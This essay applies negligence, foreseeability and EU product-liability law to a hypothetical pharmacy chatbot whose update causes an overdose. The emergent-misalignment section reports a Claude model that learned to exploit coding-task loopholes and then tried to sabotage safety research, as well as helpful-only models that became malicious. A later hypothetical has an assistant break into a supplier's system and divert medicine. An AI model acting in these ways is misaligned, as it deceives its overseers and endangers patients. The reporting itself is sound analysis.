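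Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations for hundreds of questions before fine-tuning, then used them to predict how well aligned its answer to each question would be afterwards. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores between questions. But to fit the formula, the researchers needed the fine-tuned model's scores on some of the questions. A developer could use this method to decide where to test next, but not to find out whether an update was dangerous before running it.

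They also found, more usefully for the pharmacy developer, that fine-tuning changed the activations for a new question in much the same way as for the training questions if the model had represented the two similarly beforehand. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* likewise reports more misalignment when a question's format resembled the training data. An update that shortens answers to pharmacy customers presumably uses their questions, which are probably much like questions about doses. The developer therefore had some reason to expect the update to affect dosing answers more than, say, film recommendations, though an answer can change without becoming dangerous.

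### Surprises since the discovery

Knowing about emergent misalignment hasn't stopped developers from being surprised by it. Anthropic trains some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that it can measure dangerous abilities. Evans told 80,000 Hours that some of these models turned out to have malicious tendencies of their own. Anthropic hadn't intended this, and its staff were using the models internally without knowing about these tendencies.

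Bad tendencies can also develop in something close to normal training. In another study that Evans described to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, to teach a Claude model to write code. Some tasks had loopholes that let the model score highly without doing all the work. It learned to cheat on them, and it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to coding. When the researchers had it help with safety research in a real codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. They were looking for this effect, but a developer could cause it accidentally by setting tasks with loopholes it hadn't noticed.

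### When the excuse expires

Under the first-report excuse, a developer is blameless until somebody reports the phenomenon. For emergent misalignment, at least three dates could count as the first report. Betley, Tan and colleagues released *Emergent Misalignment* as a preprint in February 2025 and presented it at a leading machine-learning conference that July. *Nature* published the longer study in January 2026.

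I think unpredictability stopped being an excuse within a few months of the preprint. The court in *Borel* expected manufacturers to keep up with research as experts would, and AI experts read preprints. In the *Peer Review File*, the researchers say other papers had cited theirs 72 times in a little over seven months. A small company might reasonably take longer than OpenAI to notice the research, but hardly until *Nature* published it.

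A date alone doesn't settle what the developer should have expected, because the first report covered insecure code and later ones widened the warning.

| If the update came out in | What researchers had reported | What the pharmacy developer could have expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | Fine-tuning can damage earlier abilities and weaken safeguards | Some loss of accuracy or safety, of an unknown kind |
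| Early 2026 | Narrow training on bad answers can cause harmful answers on many subjects | Harmful advice on other subjects, mainly if the training data contained bad answers |
| December 2026 | Some harmless data can do this too, and models differ greatly | Possibly a few percent of harmful answers, even from good training data |

In January 2025, nobody had reported that narrow training could make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. But researchers had known since at least 1989 that neural networks can lose old knowledge when they learn something new, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. As Zhang and colleagues note, a 2023 study had also found that fine-tuning on harmless answers can somewhat weaken a model's alignment. The first-report excuse would therefore still have applied if the pharmacy assistant gave a dangerous dose because of emergent misalignment, but not if it had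 lost some of its medical knowledge, a risk known long before the update. The patient may be unable to prove which caused the error, but a test of the dosing answers could have caught either.

By early 2026, several groups had produced emergent misalignment with other data, including bad medical advice. The developer could still reasonably have argued that its own data was clean. In one follow-up study, described in the *Peer Review File*, misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the medical examples, or 75% of the code examples, were bad. The forum posts about harmless data already existed, but a careful developer could have missed or doubted them.

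Unpredictability is a much weaker excuse now. If 5% of dosing answers were dangerous, roughly the rate that harmless data produced in the Llama model, a test of 60 questions would have about a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The true rate for doses could be far lower, since the Llama experiments didn't measure dosing errors and another model might react differently. The test should also use realistic customer messages, because some misalignment appears only with certain cues or formats.

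The researchers told the referees that a developer can take measures against emergent misalignment only if it knows the phenomenon exists. This is true of special remedies, such as mixing in good examples or removing persona directions, but the pharmacy developer could have asked the updated assistant 60 questions about doses in January 2025 without having heard of emergent misalignment.

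## Type of harm and manner of harm in negligence law

In January 2025 a careful developer could have foreseen that an update might make a medical chatbot's advice worse, without foreseeing that shorter answers would lead to an overdose. Negligence law requires that a careful person in the defendant's position could have foreseen the *type* of harm, meaning the general kind of injury, such as burns or poisoning. Neither the *manner* of harm, meaning the particular chain of events that led to the injury, nor the severity of the injury has to be foreseeable. If a dose that would make most people sick kills a patient with weak kidneys, a developer who is liable at all is liable for the death.

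Courts struggle to decide where the type of harm ends and its manner begins. Most of the leading cases are British and don't bind American courts, but American courts mostly follow a similar rule and face the same problem.

### How the type rule began

English courts once had a simpler rule, which held careless people responsible for all the *direct* consequences of what they did, foreseeable or not. In *In re Polemis & Furness, Withy & Co* (1921), stevedores were using a sling to move benzine, a kind of petrol, between the holds of a chartered ship. The rope knocked a wooden board into the hold, where it struck a spark that ignited petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Arbitrators found that a careful person might have expected a falling board to do some damage, but not to cause a spark. The Court of Appeal still made the charterers pay for the ship, because the fire was a direct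 result of the carelessness.

Forty years later the Privy Council, a London court that then heard appeals from Australia, rejected that rule in *Overseas Tankship v. Morts Dock & Engineering Co., Ltd* (1961), usually called *The Wagon Mound* after the ship. In October 1951 the ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it spread to a wharf about 600 feet away where men were welding. The works manager stopped the welding, but let it resume after he made inquiries and decided that the oil wouldn't burn in the open. Two days after the spill, molten metal fell on cotton waste floating on debris. The cotton set fire to the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf.

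The trial judge found that the ship's operators couldn't reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The oil had congealed on the wharf's slipways, but that damage was slight and nobody claimed for it. Under *Polemis*, the operators would have had to pay for the fire because it resulted directly from their carelessness. The Privy Council held instead that the damage must be "of such a kind as the reasonable man should have foreseen".

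The judges argued partly from an imagined case in which one careless act causes the same unforeseeable damage to two people and also causes some foreseeable damage to one of them. They thought it indefensible to compensate that person for the unforeseeable damage and refuse the other. This is a good argument against making liability for a fire depend on whether the victim also had some oil on a slipway. But it doesn't show that neither person should be compensated for the unforeseeable damage. The judges defended that conclusion on the separate ground that a slight lapse shouldn't make someone liable for every grave result.

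The owners of ships at the wharf sued over the same fire, and in 1966 the Privy Council departed from the earlier finding that nobody could have foreseen it. It decided that a careful ship's engineer would have recognized a small risk of fire and prevented it, since doing so cost nothing. The shipowners had brought different evidence from the wharf's owners, who had little reason to argue that the fire was foreseeable, because their own welders had started it.

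### Explosions, eruptions and a rotten boat

In 1958, Post Office workmen in Edinburgh went for tea and left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy and his ten-year-old uncle went into the tent to explore. The boy tripped over a lamp, which fell into the hole and broke. Paraffin vapour exploded with flames thirty feet high, and the boy fell into the hole and was severely burned.

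In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), both sides accepted that the workmen could have foreseen some injury by burning, but not an explosion. According to *Remoteness of Damages*, a 1965 article, the government's lawyer argued that a thirty-foot flame was different in kind from anything one would expect from a small lamp. The Scottish courts rejected the boy's claim because of the explosion, but the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, reversed them. Lord Reid said that the lamp was a known source of danger that had behaved unpredictably. Lord Guest saw no difference in type between burns from liquid paraffin and burns from its vapour.

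Lord Reid did accept that an outside event could prevent liability. Suppose someone carelessly lets children stand near an urn of hot tea, and the ceiling falls on the urn, spilling tea that scalds them. He thought the careless person wouldn't be liable, because the falling ceiling would be the cause of the injury.

Nine months later, the Court of Appeal refused to extend *Hughes* in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing Company Ltd* (1963). A factory worker had accidentally knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a bath of molten cyanide at 800°C. Nobody was alarmed, and two men moved closer to look. A minute or two later, the liquid erupted and burned the people nearby, including Doughty. Factories in England and the United States had used such covers for over 20 years. Only experiments after the accident revealed that great heat makes the material release water, which turns to steam and throws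 the liquid out.

Doughty's lawyer argued that the eruption was a variant of a splash, which everyone knew could burn. The judges disagreed because a splash would have travelled about a foot and come from the cover hitting the surface, whereas the eruption came from a chemical change underneath. Lord Pearce, who sat in both cases, had called the Edinburgh explosion "but a variant of the foreseeable", but thought it "quite unrealistic" to describe the eruption that way.

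The two decisions are hard to reconcile if the type of harm is simply a burn. Lord Justice Diplock gave a better explanation in *Doughty* by asking what the worker had done wrong. Knocking the cover in was careless only because it might splash someone, and no splash touched Doughty. Given what people then knew, the company could even have put the cover into the bath on purpose without being careless. In Edinburgh, leaving the lamps unguarded was careless because they might burn a child, which is what happened.

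In *Jolley v Sutton*, the courts disagreed about how broadly to describe the risk. The Law Gazette's *Tort* reports that a London council left an abandoned boat beside a block of flats for more than two years. The boat looked sound but was rotten. Two boys aged 14 and 13 propped it up with a car jack and some wood to repair it, and it fell on one of them and left him paraplegic. O'Hanlon (1998) wrote in *Law report* that the Court of Appeal found the council negligent for leaving the boat there but not liable for the injury. The court thought a careful council would have expected children to climb on the boat and fall through the planks, not to jack it up.

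The House of Lords reversed that decision in 2000. According to e-lawresources' *Jolley v Sutton*, the court described the risk as children meddling with the boat "at the risk of some physical injury". The case summary *Jolley v Sutton London Borough Council* reports that the council gained nothing by leaving the boat there and should have removed it anyway. This also mattered because removing the boat would have protected both children who climbed on it and those who tried to repair it, so the broader description required no extra precaution.

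### American courts

The most famous American case, *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), is about *who* gets hurt. A railroad guard helping a passenger onto a train knocked a package from the passenger's arms. Fireworks inside it exploded, and Helen Palsgraf, who was standing some distance away, was injured. New York's highest court held that the railroad owed her no duty, because nobody could have foreseen danger to a person in her position. Chief Judge Cardozo called negligence "a term of relation", as Kaye recounts in the *Hofstra Law Review*, meaning that people are careless towards particular others, not in general. Judge Andrews dissented, arguing that everyone owes care to everyone and that proximate cause should set the limits. Neither opinion poses much of an obstacle to the pharmacy patient's claim, since a wrong answer about a dose would most obviously hurt the customer who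 asked.

*United Novelty v. Daniels* (1949), a Mississippi case, involved harm that came about in a surprising manner. A young man was cleaning a coin-operated machine with gasoline in a small room where a gas heater had an open flame. A rat ran out of the machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back to the machine. The vapour exploded and killed the young man. The state's supreme court upheld the judgment against his employer. Gasoline is dangerous near a flame because the vapour may ignite, and the rat was only an unusual way for that to happen.

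Abungu reports that an unexpected chain of events can still defeat a claim at proximate cause, and many courts reach that result by calling one of the events a superseding cause. The case Abungu cites is weak support, because the court held that the injury was foreseeable. In that case, a collision sent a railroad engine around a circular track until it hit a passenger in a second crash. Still, the patient's lawyers couldn't be sure of defeating an argument like Karnow's, that the model's own bad judgment was a superseding cause.

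She may face a bigger obstacle before she reaches a jury. *The Hidden Legacy of Palsgraf* (Cardi, 2011) reviews how courts in every American jurisdiction use foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists. Abungu summarizes the results, and the last column of the table below applies them to the pharmacy.

| What the judge asks | How many states' courts | In the pharmacy case |
| --- | --- | --- |
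| Was this plaintiff's particular injury or risk foreseeable? | Most | Could the developer foresee that this update would lead to an overdose? |
| Did the conduct create a class of risk that includes the injury? | Some | Is an overdose one of the injuries that untested medical advice can cause? |
| Did the conduct create some general range of risk? | A handful | Can a medical chatbot injure people? |

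Even judges who ask about a class of risk often end up studying the particular facts to decide whether the injury fits the class. The courts also split about equally among emphasizing the foreseeability of the harm, of harm to this plaintiff, of the risk, and foreseeability in general. Abungu finds that little has changed since the survey, although a few more states, including New Mexico, have removed foreseeability from the duty analysis.

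Some states soften a strict test by leaving more decisions to juries. According to *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Steenson, 2023), Minnesota requires the specific facts to be foreseeable but sends close cases to the jury, and Oregon keeps the question from the jury only in the most extreme cases. In a state without such a safeguard, the developer could persuade a judge to dismiss the case because the harm occurred in a surprising manner, even if the type rule would have defeated the same argument at the proximate cause stage. Abungu proposes using broad categories at the duty stage to address this problem.

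### The problem of description

Under the type rule, a court ignores the manner of harm, but the rule provides no method for separating manner from type. Witt and Savige (2023), in *Foreseeability Conventions*, report that critics have complained about this for a century or more. Almost any event can be made foreseeable by describing it broadly enough, or unforeseeable by describing it in enough detail.

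The American legal scholar Clarence Morris illustrated the problem in the 1950s with a Texas case. A railroad had let a mudhole form where its track crossed a road, and a man with a wooden leg was helping to tow a car out of it. His wooden leg stuck in the mud, and a loop of the tow rope caught his good leg and broke it. Nobody could have foreseen that sequence of events. His lawyer, who won the case, described the accident more generally but just as truthfully, telling the court that the man had been using the highway lawfully, had slipped into a hole that the railroad had carelessly left there, and had hurt himself trying to get out.

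Detail helps the defendant so much because it makes the accident described less probable. Suppose an accident requires ten events, each with a 50% chance once the previous one has happened. The chance of the whole chain is about 1 in 1,000. But if 50 such chains end in a burn, and no two can happen together, the chance of a burn is about 5%. As with the update's 100 possible faults, the total matters to a person deciding whether to guard a manhole, because a guard would stop all of the chains. This is a good reason for a type rule, but adding up the chains doesn't show which ones belong to the same type.

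Judges have a great deal of freedom because there is no settled way to group harms. Cardi argues that this leads them to treat like cases differently. Witt and Savige cite research suggesting that courts have classified sexual misconduct as unforeseeable even though it is common.

Witt and Savige think the concept survives because courts have developed conventions. Some set how much detail a court should use, and others classify a recurring kind of event as foreseeable or unforeseeable. Their main example is from Buffalo, New York, where a badly moored cargo ship broke loose in an icy river in January 1959 and struck another ship. The two ships hit a drawbridge and blocked the river, which flooded industrial buildings for three miles upstream. A federal appeals court allowed claims for the flooding, reasoning that the damage was of the same general sort as one would expect from a drifting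 ship and came from the same forces. It later rejected claims from people who had lost money because their cargo was stuck. Courts are generally much more reluctant to compensate purely financial losses.

Conventions develop from many similar cases. American courts have decided very few cases about chatbots that injure people, so for now the pharmacy patient and the developer could each propose a description with little precedent against it.

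### Why was the conduct careless?

The best answer to the problem starts from the defendant's conduct instead of the injury. Section 29 of the Restatement (Third) limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful, which lawyers call the *risk standard*. A court identifies the precaution the defendant should have taken, asks which dangers would have led a careful person to take it, and checks whether the injury came from one of them. Under this standard, the father who hands his child a loaded gun isn't liable when the child drops it on someone's foot.

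This test explains most of the cases fairly well.

| Case | Missing precaution | Main reason to take it | What happened | Defendant liable? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Wagon Mound* (1961) | Keep the oil out of the harbour | It could foul property | It caught fire | No |
| *Hughes* | Guard the manhole | Children could burn themselves or fall in | A lamp exploded and burned a child | Yes |
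| *Doughty* | Keep the cover from falling into the bath | It could splash someone | The liquid erupted | No |
| *Jolley* | Remove the boat | It could injure children | It fell on a boy | Yes |
| *Daniels* | Keep gasoline away from the flame | The vapour could ignite | A burning rat ignited it | Yes |

The philosophers Heidi Hurd and Michael Moore object in *Negligence in the Air* (2002) that this leaves the same problem, because a risk has no single correct description either. *Jolley* supports their objection, since the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords both asked what made the boat dangerous and gave different answers. Witt and Savige reply to this kind of objection that a lawsuit has two sides, so a court doesn't have to consider every possible description. That makes the choice more manageable, but the court still needs a reason to prefer one side's description.

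The missing precaution often shows how broadly to describe the harm. A careful council would remove a rotten boat because of all the ways children might hurt themselves on it, not only because they might fall through the planks, so the broader description is the right one. But it isn't enough that the precaution would have prevented the injury. Keeping the cover out of the bath would have prevented the eruption, but the factory wasn't liable because nobody had reason to guard against an eruption.

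### The three descriptions of the overdose

The pharmacy patient's injury can be described as "some harm", "bodily injury from bad advice" or "overdose after a change of style". The first description is too broad. If foreseeing "some harm" were enough for liability, the ship's operators in *The Wagon Mound* would have had to pay for the fire, since they could have foreseen that spilled oil would make a mess.

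Describing the harm as "overdose after a change of style" is too narrow, because it includes how the model came to give bad advice, which is part of the manner of harm. A developer who insisted on this description would repeat the Scottish courts' mistake in *Hughes*, where they focused on the explosion and overlooked the burns.

The remaining description of the harm is "bodily injury from bad advice". A careful developer would re-test a chatbot's medical advice because wrong advice can injure people, whatever the cause of the error. An overdose is one of those injuries, so the patient's claim should satisfy the type rule.

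The developer's best reply would compare the update to the cover in *Doughty*, because shortening the answers looked harmless and nobody knew that it could have this effect. That is a serious argument, especially for an update released before researchers had reported emergent misalignment, but emergence gives the developer an argument about breach and very little extra help at proximate cause. If a careful developer would have had no reason to re-test the advice, releasing the update wasn't careless and the patient loses on breach. If the jury decides that releasing it was careless, that will almost certainly be because bad advice could hurt someone, and the developer can't then call an overdose a different type of harm.

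The type rule would help the developer if the patient could prove only an unrelated kind of carelessness. Suppose the developer tested the medical advice properly but skipped a privacy test that would, by chance, have revealed the dangerous doses. The developer should have run that test to stop customers' records from leaking, so the patient couldn't recover for poisoning on that ground, even though the test would have saved her.

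### A new type of harm

The type rule protects even a careless developer when an emergent capability causes a type of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose the pharmacy assistant can also order stock, and the update gives it the ability to break into other systems, years before anyone has seen a language model do so. It breaks into a supplier's system and diverts a medicine meant for a hospital, and a hospital patient dies. The developer was careless not to re-test the assistant's medical advice, but bad advice didn't cause this death, and a re-test wouldn't have been meant to prevent it. Under Cardozo's approach, the developer may not even have owed the hospital patient a duty.

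The family might have had a claim under *Polemis* if a court thought the death direct enough, but they have none under the type rule, at least for that carelessness. Owen (2009) defends the principle behind that rule, arguing that an action isn't meaningfully wrong if the person couldn't possibly have contemplated that it might produce the harm. The family could fairly answer that the developer was careless and made money from the assistant, while the patient did nothing wrong. That is a good argument for compensating them somehow, but a weaker one for making their compensation depend on whether the developer skipped an unrelated test, since the death would be just as bad if the developer had run it.

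This protection is narrower than it looks. AI systems mostly cause familiar types of harm, such as poisonings and car crashes, even when the harm comes about in a new way. A type of harm also stops being unforeseeable once people know about it. After the experiments with asbestos cement, another factory that let a cover fall into its bath could hardly have relied on *Doughty*. Similarly, a developer in December 2026 would struggle to argue that nobody could foresee a leading model breaking into a computer system. The first-report excuse is therefore more defensible for a new type of harm than for a new manner, because once people know that a model can cause a certain type of harm, a new way of causing it is usually only a difference in manner.

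The family would do best to name a more general precaution. The developer could have prevented the assistant from connecting to anything except the pharmacy's ordering page. A careful developer might do that because a program with too much access can cause many kinds of damage, including some nobody has thought of. If that is the reason for the precaution, the diverted medicine arguably falls within the risk it guards against.

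To establish that reason, the family would probably argue that developers already know models can surprise them. The trial judge in *Doughty* had accepted a similar argument. Everyone knew that some substances explode in molten cyanide, so he required the factory to take every possible precaution against dropping in anything that could. The Court of Appeal rejected this requirement. Lord Justice Diplock said it would impose a form of strict liability, making the company liable for any explosion however carefully it had checked what went into the bath.

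## Does a duty to anticipate surprises become strict liability?

Lord Justice Diplock's worry in *Doughty* is also the main objection to a duty to anticipate AI surprises. If everyone knows that models surprise their developers, every surprise is foreseeable in a general sense. A developer that tested carefully and still missed a fault could never argue that the fault was unforeseeable. Critics conclude that the developer would be liable for every surprise, whatever it had done to prevent one.

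But the objection conflates the defence that nobody could have foreseen the harm with the defence that the defendant took reasonable care. A duty to anticipate surprises removes most of the first defence, but it becomes strict liability only if the defendant also loses the second.

### What a test is worth

Hand's formula shows how the second defence can survive. Suppose an update to the pharmacy assistant has a 2% chance of causing a serious surprise, which would do $30 million of harm across the chain. The expected loss is $600,000. The developer could run a broad test for $200,000, and everyone agrees that some surprise was foreseeable.

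No test catches everything. If this one catches a share $c$ of the dangerous faults, and the developer fixes whatever it finds, then leaving the test out is careless when

$$B < c \times P \times L$$

A careful developer would run a test that catches 60% of the faults, because it prevents $360,000 of expected harm, but could leave out one that catches 20% and prevents only $120,000. The table compares what the developer can expect to pay under each rule, assuming that every victim sues.

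| | Test catches 60% | Test catches 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it careless to leave the test out? | Yes | No |
| Negligence, with the test | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Negligence, without the test | $600,000 | $0 |
| Strict liability, with the test | $440,000 | $680,000 |
| Strict liability, without the test | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Under both negligence and strict liability, a developer that wants to save money runs the better test and skips the worse one. The rules differ in who pays for the surprises that remain. If only the worse test exists, then under negligence the patients bear the whole loss from a surprise that everyone could foresee in general terms. Under strict liability, the developer bears it.

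A careless developer can sometimes escape liability. The test is worth running if it catches more than a third of the faults. If it catches 40%, leaving it out is careless, but the patient must also show that the test would probably have prevented her injury, and it would have missed the fault 60% of the time. Under the usual rule, she therefore fails to prove factual causation. Some courts compensate people for a lost chance of avoiding injury, mainly in medical cases, but a patient couldn't count on that here. With tests of this quality, a duty to anticipate surprises falls some way short of strict liability, and may even be too weak.

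### Why the patient has to name a precaution

The court can't do the calculation until somebody names a specific precaution the developer should have taken. Until then, it has no cost to compare with the risk and can't tell whether more care would have prevented the injury. The legal scholar Mark Grady, in *Untaken Precautions* (1989), pointed out that this gives the injured person a difficult choice. It's easier to show that a small precaution was worth its cost than that a large one was, but harder to show that the small one would have prevented the accident.

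The case behind Hand's formula, *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), involved a precaution against a whole class of accidents. A barge broke loose in New York Harbor, drifted into a tanker and sank. Its attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. Every vessel breaks loose occasionally, and an attendant on board during working hours could have called for help whatever the cause, so Hand didn't require anyone to have predicted this particular accident. But he wouldn't have held the owner responsible if there had been a good excuse for the attendant's absence, or if an attendant couldn't have saved the barge.

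Plaintiffs suing AI developers also identify precautions they say the developers should have taken. Ramakrishnan describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, allegedly after a chatbot encouraged him. The family alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and that the model passed. Both sides are arguing about whether OpenAI took enough care, which would be largely irrelevant under strict liability.

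The requirement protects careful developers only if courts apply it consistently. Suppose the 2% risk comes from 100 equally likely faults, and each needs a separate $20,000 test that would always catch it. Each test prevents $6,000 of expected harm, so none is worth running. After an accident, the patient knows which fault occurred and can name the test that would have caught it. If the court compares that test's $20,000 cost with the $600,000 expected loss from all 100 faults, the developer will look very careless for skipping it.

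A court would be mistaken to weigh the probability of some surprise against the cost of preventing only the one that occurred. It would find the developer careless whichever fault appeared. To avoid liability, the developer would have to spend $2 million on tests to prevent $600,000 of harm, and the critics would be right that the duty had become strict. A patient who relies on the overall risk has to name a precaution that would have reduced the overall risk.

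### When the only precaution is not to release

Sometimes no test or safeguard is worth its cost, and the only way to prevent the harm is not to release the model. Negligence law handles this less well. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the economist Steven Shavell, distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Negligence makes people take care, but careful people don't pay for the accidents that still happen, so they have too little reason to do less of the activity. For example, courts ask how carefully Weil's SUV driver drove, but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

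The pharmacy developer faces a similar choice about how often to update its assistant. Even if it runs the 60% test every time, each update leaves $240,000 of expected harm. Monthly updates would cause about $2.9 million of expected harm a year, and weekly ones about $12.5 million. Under negligence, a developer that tested every update properly would usually pay for none of this, so it would have little legal reason to prefer monthly updates. Strict liability would give it a reason by making it pay for the harm each update causes.

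Ramakrishnan replies to Weil that releasing a model can itself be careless, and *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), which he cites, gives this some support. A cricket ball had hit a woman standing outside her house. Balls had rarely been hit out of the ground, and the House of Lords found for the club because the risk was so small. But Lord Reid added that if people couldn't play cricket there without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all.

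Ramakrishnan acknowledges that judges sometimes reject such claims. A comment in the Restatement (Third) says that when someone claims it was negligent to manufacture a product at all, a court may consider the wider social consequences and decide that the manufacturer owed no duty. He thinks judges are unlikely to do this for a dangerous AI model, because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving but not the release of a system with a significant risk of serious misbehaviour. His argument is persuasive for a model that might attack a power grid. But a routine update to a pharmacy assistant is closer to the SUV driver's trip, and judges may be reluctant to ask whether the developer needed it.

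A court can still use Hand's formula if it is willing to ask whether the release itself was reasonable. The burden of not releasing is everything people would lose without the release, including customers' benefits and the developer's profits. That burden may be small for an update, because the developer can keep the old version running. If the update's shorter answers were worth $100,000 in total and the expected harm was $600,000, releasing it was careless. If the update also fixed serious errors and was worth $2 million, releasing it was reasonable even though the developer expected something might go wrong. Under strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for the harm.

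### Risks known as a class

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), workers made ill by asbestos sued its manufacturers for failing to warn them. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. New Jersey's supreme court refused to allow that defence, even assuming it was true.

One of the court's reasons applies unusually well to AI. The court said that knowledge of a product's dangers depends partly on how much its industry spends on safety research, and that making companies pay for dangers they failed to discover would encourage them to spend more. AI developers carry out much of the research on their own models, so a defence based on what scientists know would partly reward them for not looking for dangers. The court also worried that juries would struggle to decide what scientists could have discovered many years earlier.

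The same court retreated two years later in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about a young woman whose teeth had turned grey because of an antibiotic she took as a small child. The court held that the manufacturer had to warn only of dangers it knew or should have known about when it sold the drug, and it limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it required the manufacturer, rather than the plaintiff, to prove whether the information had been reasonably available, which addresses part of the concern about research.

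Most American courts now take a similar view. When Massachusetts abandoned the stricter rule in 1998, its highest court acknowledged that only a small minority of states still judged warnings with hindsight. The American Law Institute's separate Restatement on product liability, published the same year, doesn't make sellers pay for unforeseeable risks in a product's design or warnings, but it requires them to test reasonably and treats them as knowing whatever that testing would have revealed. This rule is close to the testing excuse. Not knowing about a fault wouldn't excuse the pharmacy developer if 60 dosing questions would probably have exposed it, but might if a reasonable test would have missed it.

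An English judge went further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). Over a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood was infected, but for much of the period they couldn't tell which bags. Mr Justice Burton held that the public was entitled to expect uninfected blood, and that it didn't matter whether the authority could have avoided the infections. He also rejected the development risk defence because, in his view, it covers only risks that nobody knows about. Once a producer knows that some of its products have a harmful defect, it supplies them at its own risk, even if it can't tell which ones are defective.

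This decision is the most useful precedent for arguing that knowledge of past surprises should lead to strict liability. If one in 10,000 of an AI assistant's answers about drug doses is dangerous, the answers resemble the bags of blood. A developer that knew its assistant sometimes gave dangerous answers couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't know which customer would get one.

The comparison is weaker before anyone has found the fault, because doctors knew which disease the blood could carry, whereas a developer may know only that models sometimes behave unexpectedly. If that general knowledge ruled out the defence, no AI developer could ever use it. Under a narrower, more sensible reading, a developer loses the defence for a kind of fault, such as harmful advice after narrow fine-tuning, once researchers have identified it. The decision is open to dispute even in England, where another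 judge thought in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), a case about a broken hip implant, that a court may sometimes consider whether a risk was avoidable.

Even strict liability doesn't always make people pay for unforeseeable harm. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), a tannery repeatedly spilled small amounts of a solvent, which seeped through the floor into the groundwater and contaminated a water company's well 1.3 miles away. The company relied on *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), which makes a person who keeps something dangerous on their land liable if it escapes, even if they took all reasonable care. The House of Lords held that this rule requires the *type* of damage to be foreseeable. Nobody could have foreseen the contamination when the spills happened, so the tannery won.

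The two defences therefore combine in four ways.

| | The defendant may argue that the danger was unforeseeable | The defendant may not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Reasonable care is a defence** | Ordinary negligence | A duty to anticipate surprises |
| **Reasonable care is no defence** | *Cambridge Water* | *Beshada* |

The top right cell is slightly too simple, because a developer with a duty to anticipate surprises could still argue that a completely new type of harm was unforeseeable. But that developer can also defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care, which neither kind of strict liability allows.

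### The European Union's new directive

European law is about to combine liability without fault with a narrow defence for undiscoverable dangers. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive and makes clear that software, including AI systems, is a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

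When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after its release. A recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret the rules, adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. Another recital says that a manufacturer can't escape liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". A warning that the assistant may behave unpredictably would therefore do little to protect the pharmacy developer.

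However, the European Parliament and Council kept the development risk defence. A manufacturer isn't liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The test is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. In a 1997 case about the earlier directive, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice said a European manufacturer might not be expected to know of work that a researcher in Manchuria published only in Chinese in a local journal. A preprint on emergent misalignment that anyone can download is clearly accessible.

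The recital on unexpected behaviour is compatible with this defence, because people can fail to expect something that a test would have revealed. If one dosing answer in 10,000 is dangerous, a reasonable developer might ask 200 questions and find nothing. Asking 30,000 would give it about a 95% chance of finding the fault. That much testing might cost more than it was worth, so the developer could defeat a negligence claim. It would probably lose under the directive, because the fault was discoverable, even if finding it was not worth the money.

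*When* the fault had to be discoverable is less clear. The defence refers to knowledge when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. Suppose the pharmacy developer released its assistant in January, researchers reported the relevant danger in March, and the patient was poisoned in June. The developer would say that the fault was undiscoverable in January. The patient would reply that the developer still controlled the assistant in June, and a recital that mentions only the period of control supports her. Her reading also makes more sense for AI, because a developer can withdraw an update, whereas the tannery in *Cambridge Water* couldn't get its solvent back out of the ground.

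The developer also can't argue that the fault first appeared after the original release if an update under its control caused the fault. A court must presume that the product was defective if the patient shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use, or if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect was likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions, but showing that it took care isn't enough.

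It might have more success arguing that the dose was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled under the old directive that a newspaper wasn't a defective product, even though a reader was injured after its health column said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The patient could answer that the assistant is software that produced the mistake by running, whereas the newspaper only printed one. Her argument is better because the directive expressly covers AI systems and damage that software causes through its execution, but no court has yet applied the new rules to a chatbot.

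According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024), the directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The old directive still governs products released before the 2026 date. A later update can count as a new product if it substantially modifies the old one. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment didn't foresee, and also increases the risk or creates a new hazard. An unforeseen fault could therefore help bring an old chatbot under the new law.

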